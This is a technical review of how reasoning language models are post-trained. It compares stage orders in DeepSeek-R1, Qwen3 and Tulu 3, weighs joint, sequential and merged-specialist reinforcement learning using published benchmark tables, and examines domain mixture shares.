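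DeepSeek calls the final stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal and says this is because the model had already trained extensively on reasoning. The AIME and LiveCodeBench results fit that description, but the Codeforces rating, which measures skill in programming contests, rose by 283 points, more than the difference between Dev1 and Dev3. The obvious explanation for this rise is the 1,300 steps of reasoning training.

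DeepSeek-R1 finished 4.3 points below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, probably because R1-Zero had more reasoning practice rather than because of the general data. Dev2 was already 5.1 points below R1-Zero before any general prompts had entered reinforcement learning, and the score then rose slightly in the two stages that added general data. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and 41,000 on DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero also trained its last 2,200 steps with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response, twice the earlier limit, and its performance jumped when the limit rose. The gap was larger on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics contest, where R1-Zero scored 88.1 and the final model scored 78.8, so the shortfall is not limited to science questions.

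Training on general data did not bring every skill up to the level of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval against V3's 86.1, although it was far ahead on AlpacaEval, at 87.6 against 70.0. The final mixture improved ratings from a judge model, which AlpacaEval measures, more than compliance with exact constraints, which IFEval measures.

### Qwen3 and its 3,995 reasoning prompts

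Alibaba's Qwen team also trained reasoning first and broadened the model later. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the largest models: a supervised cold start, reinforcement learning on reasoning, another supervised stage that added a non-reasoning mode, and reinforcement learning on general tasks.

Qwen3's cold start covered mathematics, code, logic and science, and every problem came with a verified answer or tests. The team used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove prompts that would be hard to verify, such as questions with several parts or requests for general writing. The team also removed questions that the older model could answer correctly without reasoning, so that the new model would not learn to rely on superficial guesses. It used the older model to label each prompt's domain and balanced the domains using those labels, but does not say what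 balance it chose.

The responses came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model. Where it kept failing, human annotators assessed its responses. The team then rejected responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, apparent guesswork, or reasoning that contradicted the final summary. It trained on few samples for few steps to establish a pattern of reasoning without fixing the model's habits too firmly before reinforcement learning.

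For the second stage, the team chose prompts that were new to the model, learnable after the cold start, and as hard as possible, and that together covered many subdomains. The final set had 3,995 pairs of prompts and verifiers, about a twentieth as many as the 80,000 reasoning prompts in DeepSeek's table.

Such a small set can still be useful for training if the model answers most prompts correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Very hard prompts need many rollouts to produce this mix. At a pass rate of 5%, about 34% of groups of 8 rollouts contain both right and wrong answers, against about 96% of groups of 64. This may partly explain why the Qwen team found many rollouts per prompt helpful, though it doesn't give the number. It also used large batches and reused rollouts from earlier versions of the model.

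During the reasoning stage, the 235-billion-parameter flagship model improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024 in 170 steps. This is strong evidence that a few thousand well-chosen prompts can be enough for a large gain in mathematics. The team reports no run on a random set of the same size, so the result doesn't show whether the selection rules caused the gain.

### How Qwen3 added general tasks

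The third stage, thinking mode fusion, used supervised training to teach one model to answer with or without a chain of reasoning. For the thinking data, the model from the second stage answered the cold-start prompts again, and the team kept its good responses. Training on the model's own output was meant to preserve what it had learned. The non-thinking data covered code, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-play, with extra translation to help languages that have little training data.

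A flag in the user's message or the system message selected the mode. The team inserted several flags at random in some conversations, and the model had to follow the latest one. The combined model could also answer from an unfinished chain of reasoning when a user set a token limit, although the team had not directly trained it to do so.

The fourth stage applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The tasks covered instruction following, output format (including the mode flags), open-ended requests, tool use, and specialised settings such as answering from retrieved documents. For tool use, the model worked through complete multi-turn exchanges with real feedback from the environment, whereas the tool tasks in Apriel-Reasoner were single-turn.

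The Qwen3 team used three kinds of reward. Programs checked responses to tasks with clear rules, such as following constraints or a required format. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored responses against a reference answer when exact matching would have rejected good ones. A reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to requests with no reference answer. Using a model to compare responses with a reference extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers can take many forms, but the scores' accuracy depends on both the judge model and the reference.

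The report names the task families in the general stage but does not give prompt counts, target shares or the number of steps. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the model trained on each domain.

### Qwen3's small losses in mathematics and code

The Qwen team tested its 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. The team created the tool-use and counterfactual tests itself. The counterfactual test measures whether the model recognises false premises in questions.

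| Benchmark | Thinking: after reasoning RL | Thinking: after fusion | Thinking: after general RL | Non-thinking: after fusion | Non-thinking: after general RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
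| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| Counterfactual questions | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

This table mostly follows a single model, unlike DeepSeek's, because the Qwen team continued training from the previous stage. In thinking mode, the two broader stages raised scores by 12 points on IFEval and 22 on tool use, but lowered them by 2.4 on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The team conjectures that training on a wider range of general tasks "may compromise its specialized capabilities in handling complex problems", and says it accepted this loss for versatility.

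The conjecture is reasonable, but the table supports only part of it. Of the 2.4 points lost on AIME, 1.9 were lost during fusion, a supervised stage. On LiveCodeBench, scores fell 1.2 points during fusion and 1.5 during general reinforcement learning. Besides adding general tasks, fusion taught the same weights to skip reasoning, which could plausibly have shortened or weakened the reasoning in thinking mode. Comparing response lengths before and after fusion would help test this explanation.

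The losses are also small, since 2.4 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem contest. The team averaged 64 attempts per problem, which removes much of the random variation. If single runs vary by about 2.8 points, as ServiceNow's researchers found for their own models, the average of 64 would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. Chance variation in sampling would then not readily explain the 1.9-point drop, but it could explain the further 0.5-point drop.

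In Qwen3's non-thinking mode, general reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 2.5 points and the GPQA Diamond score by 4.2. This mode may have had more to gain from general training because it answers without a long chain of reasoning, while the thinking mode was already near the level its specialised training had reached. The evidence fits a modest trade-off in the thinking mode better than a general conflict between reasoning and other tasks.

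### Smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones

The Qwen team used distillation instead of the four stages for its smaller models. It first trained them on responses from larger models in both modes. It then used on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes a response and training moves its probability for each token towards a larger model's. The small model learns from a teacher that has already been trained on the mixture, so the developer doesn't have to find a separate balance of rewards for every model size.

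One experiment compared this with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Both runs used an 8-billion-parameter model and only mathematics and code prompts.

| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

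Distillation did better on all three benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. The GPU hours do not appear to include training the teacher, but a company that has already trained a large model would still save compute.

The reinforcement learning row shows a gain of 5.7 points on GPQA Diamond, although the team restricted this training to mathematics and code, so practice in those domains helped with multiple-choice science questions. The gain on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, was only 0.5 points. Reasoning practice seems to have helped more with science problems than with general knowledge, although MMLU-Redux had less room to improve because the model started at 86.4.

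### Tulu 3 put the broad training first

Ai2's Tulu 3 recipe reversed the order. It began with supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of prompts, continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), and ended with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, and needs no separate reward model. Ai2's pairs included responses from the model itself and from other models.

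For the smaller models, this final stage used grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (MATH), and instructions with constraints like those in IFEval. Programs graded the responses to all three. The stage included no general chat because the models had already learned that from demonstrations and preferences. Ai2 used reinforcement learning to improve a few measurable skills in a model that was already a working assistant, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen used it to develop reasoning, which later stages broadened.

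Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes extending the recipe from models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to one of 405 billion. The training stages stayed in the same order, but the last one used only MATH. Ai2 found that this worked better for the larger model than combining MATH with GSM8K and instruction constraints, while smaller models had benefited from more varied data. Ai2 suggests that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data.

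A difference in pass rates could explain the same result, even if large models gain no special benefit from specialised data. A 405-billion-parameter model probably solves nearly all grade-school word problems before the stage begins. Ai2 trained with a value model, a second network that GRPO does not use, and the update depends on how far the actual reward differs from that network's prediction. If the model almost always solves an easy problem and the value model has learned to predict this, the problem contributes very little to training. MATH would then be the better choice only because it was the part of the mixture that was still difficult for the model. If so, a much harder set of instruction constraints might also have been worth including.

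The finding deserves some caution. Ai2 gives no scores for the rejected mixture, and it limited its tuning of other settings because training required 256 GPUs and around 35 minutes per iteration. To save compute, it also used a value model with only 8 billion parameters to estimate how well the 405-billion-parameter model would do. A different value model might have changed which data looked best.

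Ai2 reports that this stage improved MATH performance more at 405 billion parameters than at 8 or 70 billion. The gain might have been larger with more training, because the run stopped when compute ran out, before the score had levelled off. The training problems and the test came from the same collection, so the improvement shows that the model learned that kind of problem. It is much weaker evidence about whether narrow training at the end affected the model's writing or instruction following.

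### What the order of stages can show

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broad supervised training | After reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | At the start |
| Preference training | Last 400 steps | Part of the last stage | Before RLVR |
| Data in the last stage | Reasoning, then reasoning with general prompts | More than 20 general tasks | Verifiable tasks only; MATH alone at 405B |
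| Closest thing to a test of the mixture | Scores before and after the last stage | Scores after three successive stages | MATH alone against a broader mixture at 405B |

The three recipes show that more than one order can produce a capable model. Comparing their final scores wouldn't show which order is best, because the developers also started from different pretrained models and used different prompts and graders.

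Comparing checkpoints within one recipe removes the difference in pretrained models, but each stage still changed several things at once. For example, the Qwen team changed both the tasks and the graders when it moved from reasoning to general reinforcement learning. Neither the Qwen team nor DeepSeek reports a parallel run on reasoning prompts alone. Measuring the effect of order would require training two copies of one checkpoint on the same data in different orders, and the published stage tables contain no such pair.

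The last stages of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 suggest that continued practice may protect reasoning while a model learns general tasks. DeepSeek kept reasoning prompts in its final stage, and AIME rose by 1.7 points. The task families in Qwen3's final stage do not include contest mathematics, and AIME fell by 0.5 points in thinking mode. But the difference is small and the two models differed in most other ways, so the hypothesis still needs to be tested in an experiment.

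The evidence is better for skills that stayed flat in one stage and jumped in the next. Chat scores barely changed during DeepSeek's reasoning stage, then rose sharply in the stage with preference rewards. Qwen3's tool-use score rose by 7 points during fusion and by 15 during general reinforcement learning, when the model was trained with real tools. In both cases the large gain followed direct training on the skill and was too large to be noise. It is unclear how much of this training was necessary, or whether the same prompts would have helped as much at another point.

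### How later Qwen models changed the recipe

Some of Alibaba's later models dropped Qwen3's combination of reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 has no switch for turning reasoning off. Alibaba may have separated the modes because combining them weakened reasoning, or because a dedicated model is simpler to train and test. Another successor, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, reasons by default. Alibaba credits GSPO, the algorithm that Apriel-Reasoner also uses, with making that model's reinforcement learning stable and efficient.

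Alibaba disclosed more about data when it extended Qwen3 to images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two rounds of training a model to use tools while reasoning about images. In the first, the team used about 10,000 examples, mostly simple questions about an image, to train agents based on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Those agents then generated about 120,000 longer interactions across a wider range of visual tasks. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on both the original and the generated data before applying reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning procedure was nearly the same in both rounds, so the main change was the data.

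Qwen3-32B judged whether the final answer was correct, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning stage of Qwen3 had used programs for this. A larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, assessed the reasoning across several turns. A third reward concerned tool use, with a target that the same vision model had set in advance based on the task's complexity.

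## Training domains together, in sequence or separately

A developer with prompts and graders for several domains can train a model on them in three ways. Joint training puts all the domains in the same batches. Sequential training covers one domain or group of domains at a time, starting each stage from the weights produced by the previous one. Specialist merging trains a separate copy of the model on each domain, then combines the copies. Three studies from 2026 compare some of these methods by starting several runs from the same weights, but none tests all three.

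### The case for each arrangement

The argument for joint training is that a model can use what it learns in one domain in the others. If it learns to check its results in mathematics, it can do the same in science at the next training step. An update that damages another domain also soon lowers the reward in that domain. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 models jointly. MiniMax (2026) argues that reinforcement learning only on agent tasks, in which the model takes a series of actions with tools, risks catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases older skills. It also argues that when domains are trained one after another, gains in one can erode gains in another.

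Sequential training lets the developer control one domain at a time. NVIDIA calls its version Cascade RL, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three benefits. The developer can tune the training settings and curriculum to each domain. Responses within a domain take similar times to generate and check, so less hardware sits idle. The paper also says that later stages rarely lower the scores that earlier stages achieved, which is nearly the opposite of MiniMax's claim about forgetting.

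With specialist merging, each domain can have its own team, settings and schedule. It matters less if the coding specialist gets worse at following instructions, because another model still has that skill. A team can also replace one specialist without retraining the others. The difficulty comes at the last step, when the developer has to combine the specialists into one model.

### How developers combine specialists

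The cheapest method is arithmetic on the weights. If all the specialists start from the same weights θ₀ and specialist i ends at θᵢ, the difference θᵢ − θ₀ records what its training changed. Task arithmetic adds up these differences and scales the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

With five specialists, λ = 0.2 gives the plain average of their weights. A larger λ keeps more of each specialist's change but also adds more of the other specialists' changes. Other methods try to reduce conflicts between the changes before combining them. TIES, for example, keeps only the largest changes from each specialist, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages the changes with that sign.

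The alternative is on-policy distillation, which Alibaba used for its smaller Qwen3 models, but with the specialist for each prompt's domain as the teacher. For each token yₜ that the student wrote, after the prompt and earlier tokens sₜ, the training signal is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where π is the probability that each model gives to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the signal is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities reversed, it is −0.69.

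Unlike a GRPO advantage, this signal differs from token to token. It also avoids two of the distortions that make effective shares differ from target shares. The student can still learn from a prompt when all its rollouts pass or all fail, as long as the teacher's probabilities differ from its own. The signal also has the same units in every domain, so the developer doesn't have to reconcile the scales of different graders. But this stage uses no grader, so the objective doesn't reward the student for doing better than its teacher.

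### Joint training against merged specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares joint training on several domains with merging specialists trained on one domain each. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million samples, then used GRPO on five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks in a simulated workplace. Each specialist trained for 400 steps and the joint model for 1,000, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The joint model trained on the pooled datasets, which were about 25% mathematics, 22% coding, 22% science, 19% instruction following and 12% agent tasks.

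Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU hours, and distilling them into one student took another 1,452. The joint run took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the combined 17,231. In the table, BFCL v3 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) tests tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Domain's own specialist | Distilled from five specialists | Joint training |
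|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
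| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The joint and distilled models scored within half a point of each other on average, and both beat the specialists on most of the specialists' own benchmarks. The main exception was coding, where the specialist led both combined models by nearly two points on LiveCodeBench v5. On v6, it tied with the distilled model and beat the joint one by 2.3 points. The mathematics specialist had the highest score of any model on GPQA Diamond, at 58.5, ahead of the science specialist. The team suggests that the benchmark requires more reasoning and calculation than scientific knowledge.

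Most of these differences are too small to rank the methods. The team tested five of the nine benchmarks with only one response per question and reported no repeated training runs. It sampled each AIME problem 64 times, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 of them and worse on 9, according to the paper's table (its text gives 16 and 11). The four largest gains add 5.4 points to the joint model's score, more than its entire three-point lead. The result is good evidence that the other domains didn't harm mathematics much, but weaker evidence that they improved it.

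The joint run used fewer GPU hours because it took 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. Each joint step took about 10 GPU hours. The expected figure is about 8.4, based on the specialists' GPU hours per step weighted by each domain's share of the mixture, so mixing may have added around 20%. Slow coding and mathematics responses could have held up the rest of the batch, which would fit NVIDIA's argument, or responses may have grown longer as the joint run went on.

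The team also compared the joint run with specialists trained for only 200 steps each before merging, which made the total number of steps equal. Joint training averaged 61.2 and the merged model 57.0, a lead of 4.15 points. The team calls this a similar computation budget, but if every specialist step took the same amount of compute, the shorter runs would have used about 7,900 GPU hours, plus any needed for merging. The joint run probably had more compute, so its lead might be smaller with equal compute.

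On tool use, the joint model scored 60.7 and the agent specialist 59.1, although the joint model was trained on about 15,000 agent prompts and the specialist on 51,200. None of the other four specialists improved much on this benchmark. Training in other domains therefore seems to help tool use only when the model is also trained on tool use. Merging specialists in pairs with TIES produced the same pattern, and adding the coding specialist to the agent specialist raised BFCL v3 by 3.1 points.

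Merging two specialists did not always improve performance in both domains. The merged mathematics and coding model scored 2.6 points higher than the mathematics specialist on AIME 2024, but 4.6 points lower than the coding specialist on LiveCodeBench v5. Merging the coding and agent specialists produced a model that scored 1.5 points higher than the coding specialist on LiveCodeBench v5.

The merging methods scored similarly, except for plain averaging, which scored 53.7. Five other, more careful ways of merging weights scored between 60.2 and 61.0, and training the student to imitate responses written by the specialists scored 60.5. On-policy distillation scored 61.6, about half a point above the best weight merge, but took an extra 1,452 GPU hours. Joint training also left the model much worse at judging its own reasoning, a result not shown in this table.

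### A second comparison at two model sizes

*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same arrangements but tests them more precisely, with 32 responses to each question. The team, from Tencent and Fudan University, started from two finished Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The specialists trained for 300 steps and the joint run for 800. The joint corpus had the same number of examples as the one in *To Mix or To Merge* (87,699), in the same proportions, and used several of the same datasets. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their data and models were unrelated.

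| Model and benchmark | Before RL | Domain's own specialist | Weight merging | Joint training | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B: AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| 4B: IFBench | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| 4B: BFCL v3 | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B: average of eight benchmarks | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| 8B: AIME 2025 | 19.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 37.1 |
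| 8B: IFBench | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| 8B: BFCL v3 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| 8B: average of eight benchmarks | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |

Both studies find that joint training and merged specialists perform similarly on average. Here the combined models differ by at most 1.4 points, and which one leads depends on model size. Both studies also find that training on other domains as well improves mathematics. At 8 billion parameters, the joint model beat the mathematics specialist by 6.5 points on AIME 2025 with about two-thirds as many mathematics prompts.

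They also agree on compute when the figures cover the same steps. Wu, Yang and colleagues report that the joint run used 0.58 and 0.67 times as much compute as the specialists, but they leave out distillation. With distillation included, as in the 58.3% figure, joint training took 51% of the GPU hours for the smaller model and 56% for the larger one.

The two studies differ on instruction following. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model slightly beat the specialist on IFBench. In the later study, it fell short by 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 4.9 at 8 billion. Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the domain's 19% share and the lack of help from other domains. Their training curves support this explanation, since the joint model and the specialist had made similar progress after the same number of instruction-following prompts. But the share was also 19% in the earlier study,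 and in both studies the joint run used about half as many of these prompts as the specialist. The earlier specialist may already have stopped improving, perhaps because the team trained it for longer and at twice the learning rate. If so, the shortfall in the later study reflects unfinished training more than a conflict between domains, and more training steps or a larger share of instruction-following prompts should reduce it.

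The specialists' weight changes partly explain the pattern in merging. Wu, Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these changes, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In a middle layer, mathematics and science had a similarity of about 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger one. Every pair that included instruction following or agent tasks was below 0.003. When the changes are nearly unrelated, averaging five specialists keeps only about a fifth of each one's change, which helps explain why averaging does so badly.

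Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the distance that the weights move. With λ set to 0.6 for the main results, the merged 4B model kept 57% of the specialist's gain on IFBench but 95% of the gain on BFCL v3.

The merged models may also do well in mathematics partly because they write longer responses. In the 8B model, raising λ from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average response from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens, and the model increasingly reasoned at length even in non-thinking mode. The team chose a λ of 0.6 to limit this, but at about 0.5 the merged model's responses were already longer than the specialists'.

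Distillation stayed closest to the specialists on instruction following but did not beat them on average at either model size. None of the methods seemed to make new problems solvable. With 32 attempts per AIME problem, the combined 4B models solved no more problems than the original model, so training had mainly made correct answers more frequent.

### What changes when the order changes

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on the same domains in different orders, a comparison that the stage tables for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 lack. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 problems per domain and 15 passes over the data. They tested on MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA for science, and held-out problems for logic, which in this study meant working out who is lying and who is telling the truth.

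| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science → logic → mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
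| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Joint | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Mathematics scored highest when the domains were trained in a good sequence, at 84.0 against 80.4 in joint training. Science and logic scored highest in joint training, which also had the highest average. Results were broadly similar in a second set of runs that replaced logic with a collection of puzzles. Joint training scored highest on science and puzzles and had the highest average, but that average was only 0.6 points above the best sequence's.

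The comparison favors sequential training because it uses the best of six orders, chosen after seeing the test scores. A developer who had to choose an order in advance could have ended up with an average of 56. The best order beat mathematics-only training by 1.2 points, or about six problems, which is much smaller than the loss from choosing a bad order.

The order of mathematics and science had the most consistent effect. Across both sets of runs, science scored between 36 and 39 in all six sequences that put mathematics first, and between 26 and 32 in all six that put science first. Mathematics also scored lower when it came after science. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because a model that only forgot old skills would do best on whatever it had practised more recently.

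The effect of training order may depend heavily on the starting model. Before training, the model scored around 10% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%. It was probably failing to give a usable answer to many questions, so part of what it learned from the science data may have been how to answer a multiple-choice question. When the researchers trained it on science and then on mathematics alone, its GPQA score fell to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Supervised fine-tuning normally teaches such basics before reinforcement learning begins, so a fine-tuned model might be much less sensitive to order. Repeating the 12 sequences with a fine-tuned model would show how much of the effect remains.

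### How NVIDIA, MiniMax and Microsoft trained their models

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Its training is mostly sequential, but also includes a joint stage and a distillation stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through:

1. instruction following, for about 180 steps
2. joint training on three kinds of task, for about 70 steps
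3. on-policy distillation from three teachers
4. reinforcement learning on human preferences
5. tasks with very long inputs
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

Yang, Liu and colleagues trained instruction following first because this training lowered scores on chat benchmarks such as ArenaHard, while later preference training hardly affected instruction following. Starting with it also produced a model strong in instruction following that could serve as a teacher. The previous Nemotron-Cascade used a different order, and the team says the best order depends on what the model can already do.

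The joint stage contained about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool calling and 15% structured output (answers in a required format). The team grouped these domains because training on them together did not lower any of the benchmark scores it tracked, and because their responses take similar times to generate and check, which makes more efficient use of the hardware. The team does not report trying other percentages.

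The distillation stage somewhat weakens the claim that sequential training resists forgetting. One of the teachers, used for mathematics, was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. The team explains that some stages shorten the model's reasoning, which can hurt mathematics, and that careful ordering reduces such losses but doesn't eliminate them. Sequential training seems to have worked for NVIDIA with a distillation stage in the middle to repair the losses.

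Distillation made the repair in few steps. In a test on mathematics alone, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. On difficult chat prompts from ArenaHard v2, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training reached 80.7 after 160. These counts exclude the steps used to train the teachers, one of which had gone through preference training.

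MiniMax-M2, which has 230 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token, was trained in several stages that each mixed reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general data. Early stages gave more weight to reasoning and general data, and later ones to agent tasks and coding. MiniMax also raised the limit on context length separately for each domain and moved towards harder problems. This kept some of the control that sequential training offers, without dropping any domain for a whole stage. MiniMax explains the choice but doesn't report the percentages or compare the arrangement with another.

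Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. The company trained three specialists, one for reasoning in science and mathematics, one for agentic coding with tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then consolidated them into one model. This division is coarser than one specialist per domain. It keeps together tasks that are likely to help each other, but it also trains helpfulness and safety in the same run, and these can conflict when a request is risky.

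*To Mix or To Merge* lists GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as other large models whose developers trained on domains separately and then combined the results. Wu, Yang and colleagues cite MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as examples of using several domain teachers.

### Why large developers may choose differently

One reason well-funded developers train specialists is that separate training can finish sooner, even if joint training gives about the same scores for half to two-thirds of the compute. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the slowest specialist, coding, took 6,404 GPU hours. If five equal clusters trained the specialists in parallel, all of them would be ready when coding finished. Including distillation, the whole process would take as long as 7,856 GPU hours of work on one cluster, compared with 10,051 for the joint run on a cluster of the same size. Separate training would finish about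 22% sooner, but it would occupy five clusters for part of the time. A joint run spread across all five could be faster still if it used them efficiently, which gets harder as the number of processors grows.

A company that often revises its graders and data could use less compute overall by training specialists, even if a single joint run takes fewer GPU hours. If the instruction-following team found a fault in its grader after training, retraining that specialist and repeating the distillation would take about 2,600 GPU hours, based on the figures in the same study, while repeating the joint run would take 10,051. The saving would be much smaller for coding, because training the coding specialist accounts for so much of the compute.

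Tasks differ more from one another at large scale. The small studies limited responses to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, whereas in MiniMax's system one attempt at an agent task can take seconds or hours. If the trainer processes attempts in order, a slow one delays all the later ones. If it takes whichever finishes first, early batches fill with short, easy tasks and later ones with hard tasks, which MiniMax says makes training unstable. MiniMax's scheduler is a compromise between these two approaches. A developer without such a system has a stronger reason to train slow domains separately.

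Different tasks can also need different settings for generating responses. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips generated responses, so small savings in generation add up. Single-turn problems had short prompts and responses of up to 128,000 tokens, and the team turned off prefix caching (storing work on text the model has already read) to free memory. Agent tasks had long prompts and short responses, so the team relied on the cache, which held the needed text 97% to 98% of the time. A joint run would have to handle both kinds of work at once, though Microsoft AI doesn't give this as its reason for training specialists.

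The small studies also leave out some of the domains most likely to conflict. All their training rewards came from verifiers, and none of the mixtures included safety training or open-ended chat scored by a reward model. NVIDIA's clearest example of interference was between instruction following and human preferences, and neither comparison of joint training with merged specialists included that pair. Runs of 1,000 steps also don't show what happens over the many thousands that Microsoft ran, where a small conflict could accumulate or a domain with a small share of the mixture could catch up.

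On this evidence, joint training is the sensible default for a model of 4 to 8 billion parameters with verifiable tasks, as long as instruction following is watched closely. For larger models, published reports show that joint, sequential and separate training can all work, but none of these developers has published results for both a joint run and merged specialists from the same large checkpoint.

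## What experiments show about the shares of each domain

A developer who trains a model on several domains jointly has to decide how much of each to include. Most published shares come without any comparison with alternatives. A few experiments vary the shares while keeping the starting model and datasets fixed, but their results have less in common than their summaries suggest.

### Three mixtures for Apriel-Reasoner

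Pardinas and colleagues tried six mixtures on their 15-billion-parameter model, with mathematics making up between 20% and 50% of the prompts. They chose among the six using validation problems held out from each training source, and published test scores for three. One split the prompts equally among mathematics, code, logic, instruction following and function calling. Another was half mathematics and half code. The third, which they selected, was 40% mathematics, 25% code, 15% logic, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling.

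| Mixture | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 61.4 |
| Equal shares | 75.0 ± 5.5 | 67.7 ± 2.1 | 76.1 | 70.5 ± 0.5 |
| Half mathematics, half code | 75.7 ± 5.2 | 69.1 ± 1.7 | 75.9 | 67.2 ± 1.1 |
| 40/25/15/10/10 | 78.3 ± 2.8 | 69.8 ± 2.4 | 77.3 | 70.8 ± 1.5 |

The selected mixture has the highest score in every column, but only one gap is clearly larger than the noise. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics-and-code mixture scored 3.6 points below the selected mixture and 3.3 points below equal shares, a difference of ten or eleven of the 315 problems. Repeated tests of the same mixture varied by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

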